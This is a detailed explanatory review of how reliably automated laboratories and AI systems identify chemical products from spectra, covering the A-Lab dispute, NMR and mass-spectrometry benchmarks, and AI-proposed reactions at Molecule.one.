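An automated laboratory may have to check thousands of samples, and even a good checker will accept some wrong ones. Suppose the laboratory makes 1,000 samples, of which 800 are the intended compounds, and the checker passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 760 right samples and 20 wrong ones, so 2.6% of the 780 accepted samples are wrong. It also rejects 40 right samples, which are nearly a fifth of its 220 rejections.

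The share of accepted samples that are wrong depends heavily on how often the chemistry works. If only half of the samples were right, the same checker would accept 475 right samples and 50 wrong ones, so 9.5% of the accepted samples would be wrong. If only a fifth were right, the figure would be 30%. A checker that performs well on routine couplings can therefore be unreliable on unfamiliar reactions, where its users need it most.

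Errors accumulate in a long synthesis. If each of eight accepted products had an independent 2.6% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 19%. A later failure may expose the mistake, but it can also mislead the person or agent debugging the synthesis. In the failed Suzuki coupling, for example, all the calculations were based on the assumption that the bromide was the compound on the label.

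A second check helps if it can catch what the first one misses. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, 722 right samples and only 2 wrong ones would pass both. Running a second program on the same spectrum may help much less, because both programs may fail on the same isomers. A different measurement, such as two-dimensional NMR after LC-MS, is a better choice.

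The accepted samples may also become training data for the software that plans the next reactions. An error rate of 2.6% would do little harm if the errors were scattered at random, but they are more likely to be concentrated in reactions whose wrong products resemble the right ones. If all 20 came from a single reaction with 100 samples, half of them right, the laboratory would accept about 48 right samples and 20 wrong ones, so nearly 30% of the data on that reaction would be false. A model could then learn to predict the wrong isomer, and a checker trained on the same data could learn to accept it. If the laboratory recorded the 40 good samples that the checker rejected as failed reactions, a model could also learn that reactions that work do not.

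Granda, Donina and colleagues (2019), in *Author Correction*, changed the text and two figures of a *Nature* paper because the original had misidentified one of the compounds. The paper described a synthesis robot that used machine learning to search for new reactions.

### The A-Lab and its "novel" materials

The best-known dispute over automated identification concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders such as metal oxides and phosphates. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted (71%) in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the target compounds would be stable, but a major database of known crystal structures did not include them.

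Most of these solids have no separate molecules, so their identity depends on which elements they contain and how the atoms repeat through the crystal. The A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction, in which a powdered sample scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles. The positions and heights of the resulting peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged.

Szymanski and colleagues used two programs to interpret the patterns. For each target, they trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that shared elements with it. The system had no measured pattern for the target, so they simulated one from its predicted structure. They simulated 200 variations of each compound's pattern to imitate effects such as strained crystals and impurities. To identify what a real sample contained, they ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of its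 connections switched off at random, and took a vote among the results.

The second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals, including their dimensions and the proportions of different compounds, until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab counted the synthesis as a success. Otherwise, it tried another recipe.

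Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on X soon after the paper appeared. He then reviewed the products in detail with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 products that the original paper classed as full successes, including two that people had helped to make, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them.

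| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were in the predicted order | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| A very poor fit between the model and the measured pattern | 18 | KMn₃O₆ |
| A different structure in the fit from the one predicted | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| A compound that was already known | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

The most common problem was disorder. In many crystals, two metals share the same set of positions more or less at random. The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets couldn't easily represent this, so they gave each metal its own regular positions. An ordered arrangement can be a new material, but the researchers have to show that the order exists. Otherwise, they may have made the disordered version that chemists already know.

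For example, the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄ has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should give an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak, and the structure used for the fit was disordered. The spacing of the atoms also suggested a known material, a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. These oxides mix in any proportion, and the length of the repeating unit changes almost in a straight line from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. With three magnesium atoms to one nickel, the length should be about 4.203 ångströms, which matches the value in the A-Lab's structure file.

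Diffraction could not show whether Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ was ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two versions give nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with a known disordered compound and some tin oxide.

In other cases the fit itself was bad. The model for KMn₃O₆ did not reproduce some of the strongest peaks in the measured pattern, while a known compound with a similar composition, K₀.₃MnO₂, matched the main peaks. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at a "completely novice human level".

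Leeman and colleagues also criticise looking only for evidence that the target is present. They argue that a claim to have made a new material should include an attempt to explain the data with known ones, including leftover starting materials and likely by-products. Even an excellent fit doesn't prove a structure, because different structures can produce the same powder pattern. Their own analysis used measurements reconstructed from published images, which lowered the quality of the data, and they don't present their alternative fits as definitive.

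Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he posted more data and argued that they confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support the claim of novelty, which depends on what was in the samples.

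The article has since had a substantial correction. Its title now refers to the synthesis of "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the number of successes has fallen to 36 out of 57, or 63%. These are not the same 36 products that Leeman and colleagues examined. Four more results are inconclusive because other known compounds could explain the patterns. The article now describes the targets as new to the laboratory, meaning its recipe software had not trained on them, and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of them. A summary on the article's page still mentions 41 novel compounds.

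The team also refined all the patterns by hand and report that, for each of the 36 remaining successes, they could fit the data satisfactorily only by including the target. This answers part of the criticism about poor fits. However, the corrected article counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the result doesn't show that the A-Lab made the ordered structures that the calculations predicted. The remaining claim is that a robot can often make a requested composition without a recipe for that compound. This is still interesting, but it is much weaker than a claim to have discovered 41 materials.

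Misidentification could also have affected the A-Lab's later experiments. The system built a database of 88 reactions between pairs of solids and used it to skip recipes whose outcome it could predict, which reduced the number of possible recipes by up to 80%. If it had misidentified an intermediate, it might have skipped a recipe that would have worked. Szymanski and colleagues say the software generally identified a sample's main component reliably, but that mixtures remained difficult.

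Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach seems better suited to molecular compounds, because changing a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way. That would help with disorder, but organic chemists would still have to distinguish isomers.

### Structures that chemists got wrong

Human experts make the same kind of mistake. Howarth and Goodman note that incorrect structures are still common in the chemical literature, and that chemists discover many of them only after an expensive total synthesis. A team makes the published structure and finds that its spectra don't match those of the natural product.

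This happened with diazonamide A, a compound from a sea squirt. Chemists published a structure in 1991, supported by X-ray crystallography of a close relative. A decade later, Patrick Harran's group at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center made a compound with that structure and found that it was not the natural product. One of the original team's main errors was mistaking a nitrogen atom with a hydrogen attached for an oxygen atom. Both have eight electrons, so they scatter X-rays very similarly.

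Other revisions change only how the atoms are arranged in space. In a 2016 paper listed in Goodman Group's *Assignment of stereochemistry and structure using NMR and DP4*, researchers used a version of DP4 to reassign part of hemicalide, a compound from a marine sponge, then synthesised the revised section. ChemistryViews reports that the original DP4 study applied the method to 21 natural products that chemists had either misassigned or resolved only by making many diastereomers.

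Howarth and Goodman tested whether DP5 could have caught such errors before publication. They used it to score 13 published structures and the revised structures that later replaced them. DP5 gave 12 of the 13 originals a probability of zero or close to it. In three of the cases it also gave the revised structure a low probability, so a low score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a structure is wrong. In the one case it missed, DP5 gave the rejected structure a higher probability than the correct one. The correct molecule contained many bromine atoms, which probably made the calculated shifts less accurate.

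## How well do AI systems identify compounds from instrument data?

A program can work out a compound's structure from its spectra in several ways. A neural network trained on pairs of spectra and structures can predict the structure directly. A search program can propose many structures, predict the spectrum of each and keep those that best match the measured spectrum. A general-purpose language model can reason from a list of peaks, much as a chemist would, and use software tools for calculations and checks. Some of the newest systems combine these methods.

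Researchers usually report top-*k* accuracy, the share of compounds for which the right structure is among the program's first *k* answers. Even with a high top-15 score, someone still has to choose among fifteen candidates. An unattended laboratory needs a high top-1 score or a dependable way to pick the right structure from the list.

### Models that turn spectra into structures

NMRElucidator, a 2025 model from Hu and colleagues, predicts a compound's structure from ordinary hydrogen and carbon NMR spectra, without the molecular formula. A neural network compresses the hydrogen spectrum into a set of numbers, and the program adds the positions of the carbon peaks. A transformer then writes the structure as a SMILES string, one symbol at a time. It picks each symbol at random from the five most likely, so repeated runs can give different structures. The team generated 15 answers for each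 compound.

The transformer first trained on an easier task, rebuilding whole molecules from lists of their small fragments. After training on 88 million molecules from PubChem, a public database, it rebuilt 97.8% of test molecules within 15 attempts. This pretraining raised its later top-15 accuracy with spectra by 22 percentage points.

NMRElucidator's top-15 accuracy was 60.4% on simulated spectra of molecules with up to 40 non-hydrogen atoms, but only 21.5% on real spectra, even after the team fine-tuned the model on 50 real examples. Solvent peaks, impurities and noise make real spectra harder to read.

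Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained *NMRTrans* only on experimental spectra, which they extracted from the chemical literature, rather than on simulated ones. Many earlier models read a spectrum as an ordered sequence, so a peak's place in the list can affect the answer. That order has no chemical meaning, since a list that starts at 0 ppm describes the same spectrum as one that starts at 12 ppm. NMRTrans treats the peaks as an unordered set, so shuffling them can't change its prediction.

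NMRTrans receives the position and area of each hydrogen peak, the pattern into which neighbouring hydrogens split it, and the spacings within that pattern. It receives only the position of each carbon peak, because the areas in a routine carbon spectrum are unreliable. The network condenses all the peaks into 32 summaries and processes each peak using those summaries, which limits the influence of stray peaks. The user can also supply the compound's formula.

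On experimental spectra, NMRTrans had the right structure among its first ten answers for 61.15% of compounds, compared with 43.33% for the strongest earlier method. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the real training data and how much from the new design.

Spectra from the literature are also cleaner than spectra from an instrument. A chemist has usually decided which peaks belong to the compound and listed only those, leaving out solvent and impurities. Espejo Morales and colleagues chose not to test their system on these lists, because they vary with the person who wrote them and don't reflect the data a program would receive in a laboratory.

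### Adding what went into the flask

A chemist checking a product almost always knows the starting materials. In *Context-Aware Automated NMR Structure Elucidation*, Hu, Tubb and colleagues (2026) gave NMRElucidator the same kind of information. They used the search tools of AiZynthFinder, the planner that AstraZeneca's agents call, to work backwards from about two million molecules and generate possible precursors up to five steps away. They then trained the new model on spectra together with these precursors, using an average of 53 different precursor sets per molecule.

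Precursors one step away from the target, given as hints, raised top-1 accuracy from 38.9% to 85.4% and top-15 accuracy from 60.4% to 95.4%. Precursors five steps away still added about eight points. Precursors with almost no resemblance to the target lowered top-15 accuracy by less than three points.

Much of this accuracy doesn't depend on the spectrum. When the precursors were one reaction step from the product, a version of the model given only the precursors included the right structure among its 15 answers about 86% of the time. That is plausible because some precursors, such as benzylamine and a carboxylic acid, have one obvious product.

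The test doesn't cover reactions that form an unexpected product, which is when a chemist most needs the spectrum. The planner worked out every set of precursors from the correct answer, so they could always plausibly form it. If a side reaction took over in a real flask, the starting materials would point towards the wrong compound. A model trained this way might favour the expected product, which is the mistake the laboratory is trying to catch. The test spectra were also the same simulated ones as before.

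### Scoring candidates by their predicted spectra

A search program starts from candidate structures rather than the spectrum. It compares each candidate with the spectrum, and often modifies the ones that fit best and tries again. It also has to find the candidates itself, whereas DP4 only compares those that the chemist supplies.

Researchers commonly identify an unknown substance by comparing its mass spectrum with a library, but this fails if the library doesn't contain the molecule. *Rapid Prediction of Electron−Ionization Mass Spectrometry Using Neural Networks*, by Wei, Belanger and colleagues, addresses this problem by predicting spectra, which makes it possible to recognise a molecule whose spectrum nobody has recorded.

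The method can only be as good as its predictions. In *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (June 2026), Kamber compared three of Anthropic's Claude models with ChemDraw and MestReNova, the standard programs chemists use to predict NMR spectra. He chose 20 compounds from four structural families before generating any predictions. The compounds came from preprints posted after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised the spectra from those papers.

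Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest mean error for hydrogen, 0.079 ppm. MestReNova's hydrogen error isn't directly comparable because it covers only 267 of the 401 hydrogen atoms. For carbon, Opus 4.7 and MestReNova were effectively tied, with mean errors of 1.37 and 1.48 ppm. The Claude models were much better at predicting the spacings within split peaks. They came within 0.5 hertz 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 26% to 35% for the two conventional programs, although the test included only 33 such spacings.

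The scoring makes every program look somewhat more accurate than it is. Kamber paired predicted and measured peaks to minimise the differences, without checking which atom each prediction was for. A program that swapped the predicted peak positions of two hydrogens would therefore get the same score as one that assigned them correctly.

It is striking that a language model with no special training in chemistry can match dedicated software. But a typical error of 1.4 ppm for carbon is too large to separate many diastereomers. Checking against a second program may not help, because all the tools gave slightly low values for carbonyl carbons and could give the same wrong value.

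### Reasoning from peaks

Espejo Morales and colleagues treat structure elucidation as a search run by a language model. Their agent receives the molecular formula and a rough list of peaks that ordinary software extracted from the raw NMR files. It can discard noise and correct the scale. It then works out which fragments could produce the peaks, assembles them into whole molecules and applies the consistency checks described earlier. The underlying language model received no extra training on spectra, and the agent can't write code or search the internet.

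In one example, the formula C₁₄H₈O₂ fit both anthraquinone and phenanthrenequinone, which each have three fused rings and two carbonyl groups. Anthraquinone is more symmetrical, so it has only two kinds of hydrogen, while phenanthrenequinone has four. The spectrum showed four, so the agent identified the compound as phenanthrenequinone.

The team tested several language models on three collections of real spectra. They also gave the same data to two general coding agents, which could write Python but had none of the specialised tools. The table shows how often the first answer was right.

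| Test compounds | Agent with Kimi K2.6 | Agent with GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 in Codex, without the tools | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, without the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules used in teaching | 81% | 80% | 62% | 56% |
| 15 molecules also given to graduate students | 71% | 67% | 40% | 24% |
| 34 drug-like molecules from AstraZeneca | 21% | 8% | 13% | 7% |

The graduate students, who had infrared spectra to help them, scored 67% on their set. The agent scored 71%, a lead of less than one molecule in 15. When a second answer also counted, the students led by 82% to 76%. "Comparable to graduate students" is therefore a fair description of this result, but it applies only to these small molecules.

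The specialised tools clearly helped on the first two collections, where GPT-5.4 with the tools beat the newer GPT-5.5 without them. GPT-5.5 did better on the AstraZeneca molecules, so the tools alone don't make a model good at difficult structures. Kimi K2.6, the best model on those molecules, got four out of five wrong and took an average of 66 minutes per run, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4.

Models trained on spectra do better when their training included enough similar data. On the teaching compounds, one such model reached 96% after further training on experimental spectra. On the AstraZeneca molecules, another model trained on similar compounds gave the right structure as its first answer for only 12%, but included it in its first five answers for 44%, compared with 29% for the agent. A company with thousands of spectra from related compounds might benefit from training a model on them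 and having an agent examine its suggestions.

### Fifteen structures and a cleaner set of data

Kamber also asked Claude Opus 4.7 to work out 15 structures. For eight simpler molecules, the model received only the HRMS result and lists of hydrogen and carbon peaks. For seven denser ones, with features such as fused rings or two rings sharing a single atom, it also received the structure of the starting material. The model tried each problem three times and could offer up to three ranked structures per attempt.

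Opus 4.7 found all eight simpler structures on every attempt. It found four of the seven denser structures on all three attempts and the other three on two of three attempts, for a total of 18 successes in 21 attempts.

These results differ greatly from the same model's 24% and 7% in the table, but the tests differed in almost every respect, including the molecules. For these results, a chemist had selected compounds with complete, consistent data and typed in the peaks by hand. Kamber ignored stereochemistry, while Espejo Morales and colleagues counted any stereochemical error as a wrong answer. Extra guesses explain only part of the gap, because Opus 4.7 reached just 33% on the students' molecules even with five answers. Together, the two tests suggest that the model could often solve a moderately complicated structure once someone had cleaned up the spectrum, but had trouble starting from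 the instrument's files.

The split between simple and dense molecules also hides some failures. Kamber says he supplied the starting materials because the model could otherwise loop on the densest structures without reaching an answer. Those seven molecules were not scored without the starting materials, so the test can't show how much the hint helped. He would like to repeat the prediction test on several hundred compounds from 20 to 30 structural families, with at least 15 compounds in each.

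Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are no longer their makers' best models, and newer ones would probably score higher on both tests. Anthropic's next analytical study used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on raw files, but the task didn't include proposing a structure.

### One sample from raw files to a report

*Automated processing of raw NMR and LC-MS data with Claude Opus 5* (Kamber, 2026) covers one routine sample that a contract laboratory had already analysed. Claude worked in Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers, and received the raw hydrogen NMR file in one session and the raw LC-MS file in another. Each prompt was a few short sentences long.

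A raw NMR file contains a fading radio signal that software has to turn into a spectrum. The software separates the signal into its frequencies, adjusts the peaks so that they point upwards, flattens the baseline and sets the scale from the solvent peak. It then measures the area of each peak. Claude did all this in 23 minutes, using 91 tool calls, and returned a table of 18 signals. The areas that could be matched with the laboratory's agreed to within 0.08 of a hydrogen. Claude's table lacked four weak signals that were in the laboratory's analysis.

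The laboratory's operator had spent 1 minute and 49 seconds on the same processing. At these speeds, an operator would spend about three hours entering commands for 100 spectra, while a single Claude session at a time would take 38 hours. With 100 sessions running in parallel, Claude could in principle finish in under half an hour while the chemist did something else. But if the chemist then spent two minutes checking each result, the checking would take more than three hours, and there would be no saving in labour.

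The case for automation is stronger if it also covers interpretation and writing up. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) estimates that a chemist usually takes half an hour to an hour to fully analyse a sample. The contract laboratory delivered its finished report four days after recording the first spectrum, though much of that delay was probably waiting time. Parallel, unattended processing could remove some of the waiting even if it saved little labour.

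Claude also noticed four broad peaks that looked like signals from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It recommended the standard test, adding heavy water. These hydrogens swap with deuterium, and their peaks shrink or disappear. The laboratory had already run this experiment, with an added acid, so Kamber gave Claude the data in a second file.

Claude's first answer included a figure with a headline saying that all four peaks had disappeared. An automatic check built into Claude Science found that the headline contradicted Claude's table, and that the table was based on out-of-date data. Claude then compared the areas of matching regions in the two spectra and corrected the number of missing peaks to two. A third peak was still there, and the fourth was in a region that also contained a water signal, which made the before-and-after comparison unreliable.

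Claude pointed out that exchange with heavy water could not explain the whole change around one of the two remaining disappearances, because that region had lost a sharp signal as well as the broad one. The self-correction is encouraging because no person prompted it. It also shows that a system can process a spectrum accurately and still draw a false conclusion that a hurried chemist could easily have copied into a report.

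The LC-MS file was in an undocumented format that Claude had no software to read. Claude worked out how the file stored its numbers and confirmed this by exactly reproducing the instrument's ion totals for all 2,664 scans. After 19 minutes it reported one main component with a mass of 504, which matched the laboratory's result. The instrument measures mass only to the nearest whole unit, so many formulas could fit.

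Anthropic's announcement presents the purity result as a match, 96.4% from Claude and 96.33% from the laboratory. Each figure is the main peak's share of the total peak area in a chromatogram, which records how much ultraviolet light the material leaving the column absorbs, but the two totals included different peaks. Claude counted three, one of them from material that the column hardly held back. The laboratory started counting later in the run and included seven.

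Calculated the same way as the laboratory's figure of 96.33%, the purity from Claude's own peak areas is 98.8%. According to the technical report, five of the laboratory's small peaks barely appeared in the chromatogram that Claude reconstructed. Claude would thus have found about 1.2% of impurities where the laboratory found 3.7%, missing roughly two-thirds of them. This difference can matter because, if a chemist took the figures at face value, 98.8% would meet the 97% purity that the journal Organic Syntheses requires and 96.33% would not.

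The test used one sample, and its main component was easy to find. It is good evidence that Claude can read unfamiliar instrument files, but little evidence of how often its conclusions would be right across a whole batch.

### Google DeepMind's tools for mass spectra

In tandem mass spectrometry, an instrument selects an ion, breaks it up and weighs the pieces. *MassSpecGym* (2024), a benchmark for interpreting such data, describes this as the most widely used technique for working out the structures of molecules in biological and environmental samples.

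The ion of the amide from the earlier examples has a mass of 318. If the bond between the carbonyl group and the nitrogen breaks, the piece with the two linked rings can appear at 211. The reversed amide can't form that piece as easily, but it can give one at 200 that contains the linked rings and the nitrogen. Moving the methoxy group around its ring changes none of these masses.

杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌推出 Mass Spec Skills 质谱识别工具* that researchers can identify only about 5% of the spectra they collect, or 10% for human samples, by comparing them with libraries of measured spectra. Many of the unidentified molecules are listed in chemical databases, but without a measured spectrum for comparison.

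*Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a set of tools that lets Google's Gemini models use these databases. The agent cleans up the spectrum and searches the libraries. If that fails, it works out possible formulas, retrieves known structures with those formulas, simulates how each would break apart and compares the simulated fragments with the measured spectrum. It then presents the evidence to a chemist. The language model chooses the steps and evaluates the results, while conventional software does the exact calculations.

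EconoTimes' *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash Matches Frontier Models at 97% Accuracy* (2026) reports DeepMind's test of three Gemini models on 100 spectra, with three attempts at each. All three scored about 97% with tools and internet access, but none reached 4% without either. With internet access alone, the two larger models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were wrong on about a quarter to a third of attempts, while the small Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong on more than three-quarters.

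The tools therefore made a cheap model as accurate as the expensive ones. They also cut the text Flash generated per attempt by nearly three quarters. For a laboratory with thousands of spectra, that could matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

The 97% applies to test compounds that DeepMind confirmed were all in PubChem, so the agent always had a correct answer to find. The team also left out spectra with too few useful fragments. The spectra came from a public collection of compounds made by Enamine, and neither news report says whether the library search could have found the test spectra themselves. Enamine's compounds are mostly products of well-tested reactions, unlike many of the molecules in a plant or soil extract.

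If a molecule isn't in any database, the agent can suggest a formula and some likely fragments but can't confirm a structure. The tools therefore suit a biologist looking for known molecules better than a chemist who has just made a new one. The chemist could add the intended product to the list of candidates, but would then be testing whether that structure fits the data, which has the same limits as any other verification.

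### Where accuracy falls

Larger molecules are harder to identify because they have more possible structures and their peaks are more likely to overlap. Without precursors, NMRElucidator's top-15 accuracy was only 15% for molecules with 40 non-hydrogen atoms.

Models are less accurate on molecules containing unusual elements because their training data includes few examples. NMRElucidator's top-15 accuracy was 44% for molecules containing silicon, 39% for boron and 25% for phosphorus. These figures rose above 90% when the precursors one step away contained the element, but most of that gain disappeared when they didn't. A formula from HRMS would also reveal the element, but NMRElucidator doesn't use one.

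Most of these NMR tests assume that the sample is a single compound. A mixture of isomers, such as the school's final product, produces extra peaks. These could make the agent from Espejo Morales and colleagues reject the correct structure, unless it first recognised the mixture and ignored the extra peaks.

Impurities cause a milder form of the same problem. Diltiazem, a heart medicine, has 22 carbon atoms, but the agent was given 29 carbon peaks and had to decide which to ignore. It correctly suspected that the signal near 40 ppm came from the solvent. In other cases it couldn't reconcile the peaks with the formula and got stuck in long loops of reasoning. It also tended to settle on one family of molecules early and had difficulty reconsidering. A chemist can often resolve such doubts by purifying the sample again or recording another spectrum, but this agent had only the files it was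 given.

Some tests count stereochemistry, which lowers scores, and others ignore it. Kamber left it out, as did Hu and colleagues, who removed it from the molecules on which they first trained NMRElucidator. Espejo Morales and colleagues counted it, so some of their agent's answers were marked wrong even though every atom was connected correctly.

Products that closely resemble their starting materials can also mislead a model. In the November work by Hu and colleagues, top-15 accuracy peaked at 95.8% when the precursors were fairly similar to the target, then fell to 90.6% when one was nearly identical. The model sometimes returned the precursor instead of the product. The two could differ by a single CH₂ unit, as in the conversion of the methyl ester to the acid in the earlier synthetic route. A chemist checking whether that reaction worked needs the model to detect this change, though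 LC-MS would usually distinguish the two compounds because their masses differ by 14 Da.

Isomers are harder to check. Two compounds that differ only in the position of a methoxy group may come from very similar starting materials, and their carbon peaks may differ by little more than the prediction error. Kamber, Hu and colleagues, and Espejo Morales and colleagues all tested their systems on one-dimensional spectra, without the two-dimensional NMR that chemists often use to tell such isomers apart.

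## How much of a research project have AI agents carried out in a real chemistry laboratory?

A research project involves choosing a question worth pursuing, then planning, running, debugging and checking reactions. Coscientist, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that Daniil Boiko and others at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2023, was an early landmark. When the researchers asked it for a Suzuki coupling and a related reaction, it looked up conditions on the web, calculated volumes and wrote code for a pipetting robot. Its first program used the wrong name for a heating command, which it corrected by reading the robot's documentation. Both products formed, but people had chosen the reactions, which were already well known, and moved the plates by hand.

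In two projects in 2026, researchers asked an AI system to suggest the chemistry as well. Both used the laboratory of Molecule.one, a company with offices in Poland and California. Its platform, Maria, combines AI chemistry agents with machines that run reactions in microlitres (thousandths of a millilitre). Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* lists a capacity of 12,000 reactions a week, and Molecule.one (2025) reported more than 200,000 reactions in the previous 12 months.

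### A surprising additive

The Chan–Lam coupling uses copper to bond nitrogen to a carbon from a boronic acid, the same kind of ingredient as in a Suzuki coupling. Carbon–nitrogen bonds are common in medicines, but the reaction has historically given low yields with primary sulfonamides, in which the nitrogen is attached to a sulfur atom and carries two hydrogens. One reason is a side reaction called oxidative deboronation, which destroys the boronic acid before it can couple.

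OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4, working with Maria, found an additive that improves the reaction. GPT-5.4 received the first prompt on 4 March 2026, then generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists read the few highest-ranked proposals and selected four to test in the laboratory. The most successful, OAI-M1-03, was to add mild oxidants such as TEMPO, a stable radical (a molecule with an unpaired electron).

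Accounts differ on how much of the idea came from the model. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* credits GPT-5.4 and Maria with picking the research area. The project's leader at the company, who blogs as sjastrzebski, describes a smaller role for the AI in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (2026). In that account, chemists asked GPT-5.4 whether a broad strategy could improve a class of reaction, and the goal in this case was to improve the Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing. So people chose the reaction and the purpose, and the model chose the sulfonamides and the oxidants.

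GPT-5.4 arrived at TEMPO indirectly. It started with an idea about greener solvents, then moved to a question about the reaction's mechanism. Chemists then told it to keep the same range of starting materials but "explore different reaction conditions". In earlier work on the Chan–Lam coupling, chemists had used TEMPO mainly as a probe. TEMPO traps other radicals, so if adding it stops a reaction, radicals are probably involved. The model appears to have connected this use with TEMPO's role as an oxidant in related chemistry.

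Even then, the model gave TEMPO little chance of raising the yield and included it mostly as a way to study the mechanism. According to sjastrzebski, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority if experiments had been scarce. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the laboratory, which could test an unpromising idea thousands of times.

Maria turned the proposal into detailed instructions, ran the reactions and analysed the raw data. TEMPO stood out among ten oxidants in the first round. GPT-5.4 then reanalysed the results and proposed a second, narrower round, which showed that a much cheaper relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked almost as well. Price matters because the method needs about as much TEMPO as starting material, whereas a catalyst would be needed only in trace amounts.

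The two rounds came to 10,080 reactions. OpenAI says this is more than a chemist running three reactions every day would manage in a decade. That is true for a chemist who works only on weekdays, but working every day would give about 10,950. At Maria's stated capacity, the 10,080 reactions would take less than a week. The project still took three months, until 4 June, when the team sent its results to outside experts. Most of that time must have gone on choosing ideas, preparing materials, interpreting data, repeating reactions, writing and working on the other three proposals.

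### How good is the improved reaction?

Under the best conditions, the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids and 83% of the sulfonamides. The share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. This is probably the more useful figure for medicinal chemists, who often need only a few milligrams of a compound to test.

Microlitre reactions can behave differently from larger ones, so chemists repeated the reaction by hand at ordinary laboratory scale with 14 pairs of starting materials. TEMPO raised the yield for 11 pairs and more than doubled it for eight. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, points out that TEMPO lowered the yield for the other three. If TEMPO made no difference and each pair's yield were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise only about 3% of the time. Together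 with the thousands of plate reactions, this is convincing evidence that the effect is real.

Yields on a plate vary by chance, so the best of ten oxidants in a single screen will tend to look better than it is. Repeating the work by hand with a fresh set of reactions also avoids that bias, provided nobody chooses the pairs because they did well the first time.

Nobody yet knows exactly why TEMPO helps, and OpenAI lists the mechanism among the things still to be worked out. According to Buntz's summary, the preprint reports that TEMPO suppressed oxidative deboronation as well as improving the coupling, which is a little odd for an added oxidant. Mechanism was also a weak point of the model, whose explanations of how the reaction might work were plausible but sometimes unclear or simplistic, according to sjastrzebski.

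Maria also tested the other three proposals in the same three months. OpenAI says the experiments proved OAI-M1-02 and OAI-M1-04 and disproved OAI-M1-01, and that analysis was continuing. Three successes out of four is a high rate for new chemical ideas, but chemists had picked those four from the top of a very long list. Since nobody tested the proposals the chemists turned down, this rate reflects the judgement of both the model and the chemists.

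### Deleting a nitrogen atom

In November 2026 Molecule.one announced a second project, this time with Google DeepMind and its model Gemini 4 Argon instead of GPT-5.4. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* calls the process G-M1-001-RA. It links amines and aldehydes, two of the most common kinds of building block, through a carbon–carbon bond.

Amines and aldehydes normally join through the amine's nitrogen. For instance, benzylamine and benzaldehyde can give dibenzylamine, in which a nitrogen atom links two CH₂ groups. If a second reaction removes that nitrogen and bonds the two carbons directly, the product is bibenzyl. Chemists call such a change to a molecule's framework skeletal editing.

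Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago had already reported the deletion in 2021, using a reagent that converts many amines of this type into an intermediate that expels its nitrogen as gas. According to Chemistry World, the two carbons next to the nitrogen seem to become radicals, which join before they can escape the surrounding solvent molecules. At least one of these carbons needs a neighbouring group, such as a benzene ring, to stabilise the radical. The new process runs both stages in one pot, which saves the work of isolating the amine in between, but every ingredient then has to be compatible with all the others.

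The fullest news account is by Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, which draws on interviews with TechCrunch and on the team's preprint. The project went as follows:

- **2 October.** The team asked Gemini and Maria for several new ideas, much as a professor might ask a graduate student. It suggested that they consider promising new reagents and required a one-pot procedure.
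- **5 October.** The system had an idea and a detailed plan.
- **12 October.** Maria spent 30 minutes laying out 384 experiments, and chemists then adjusted them.
- **14 October.** The robots ran the experiments.
- **20 October.** Maria's analysis was finished. Some promising intermediates had formed, but the nitrogen was still there.
- **1 November.** After more work by chemists and a second round of automated experiments, the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

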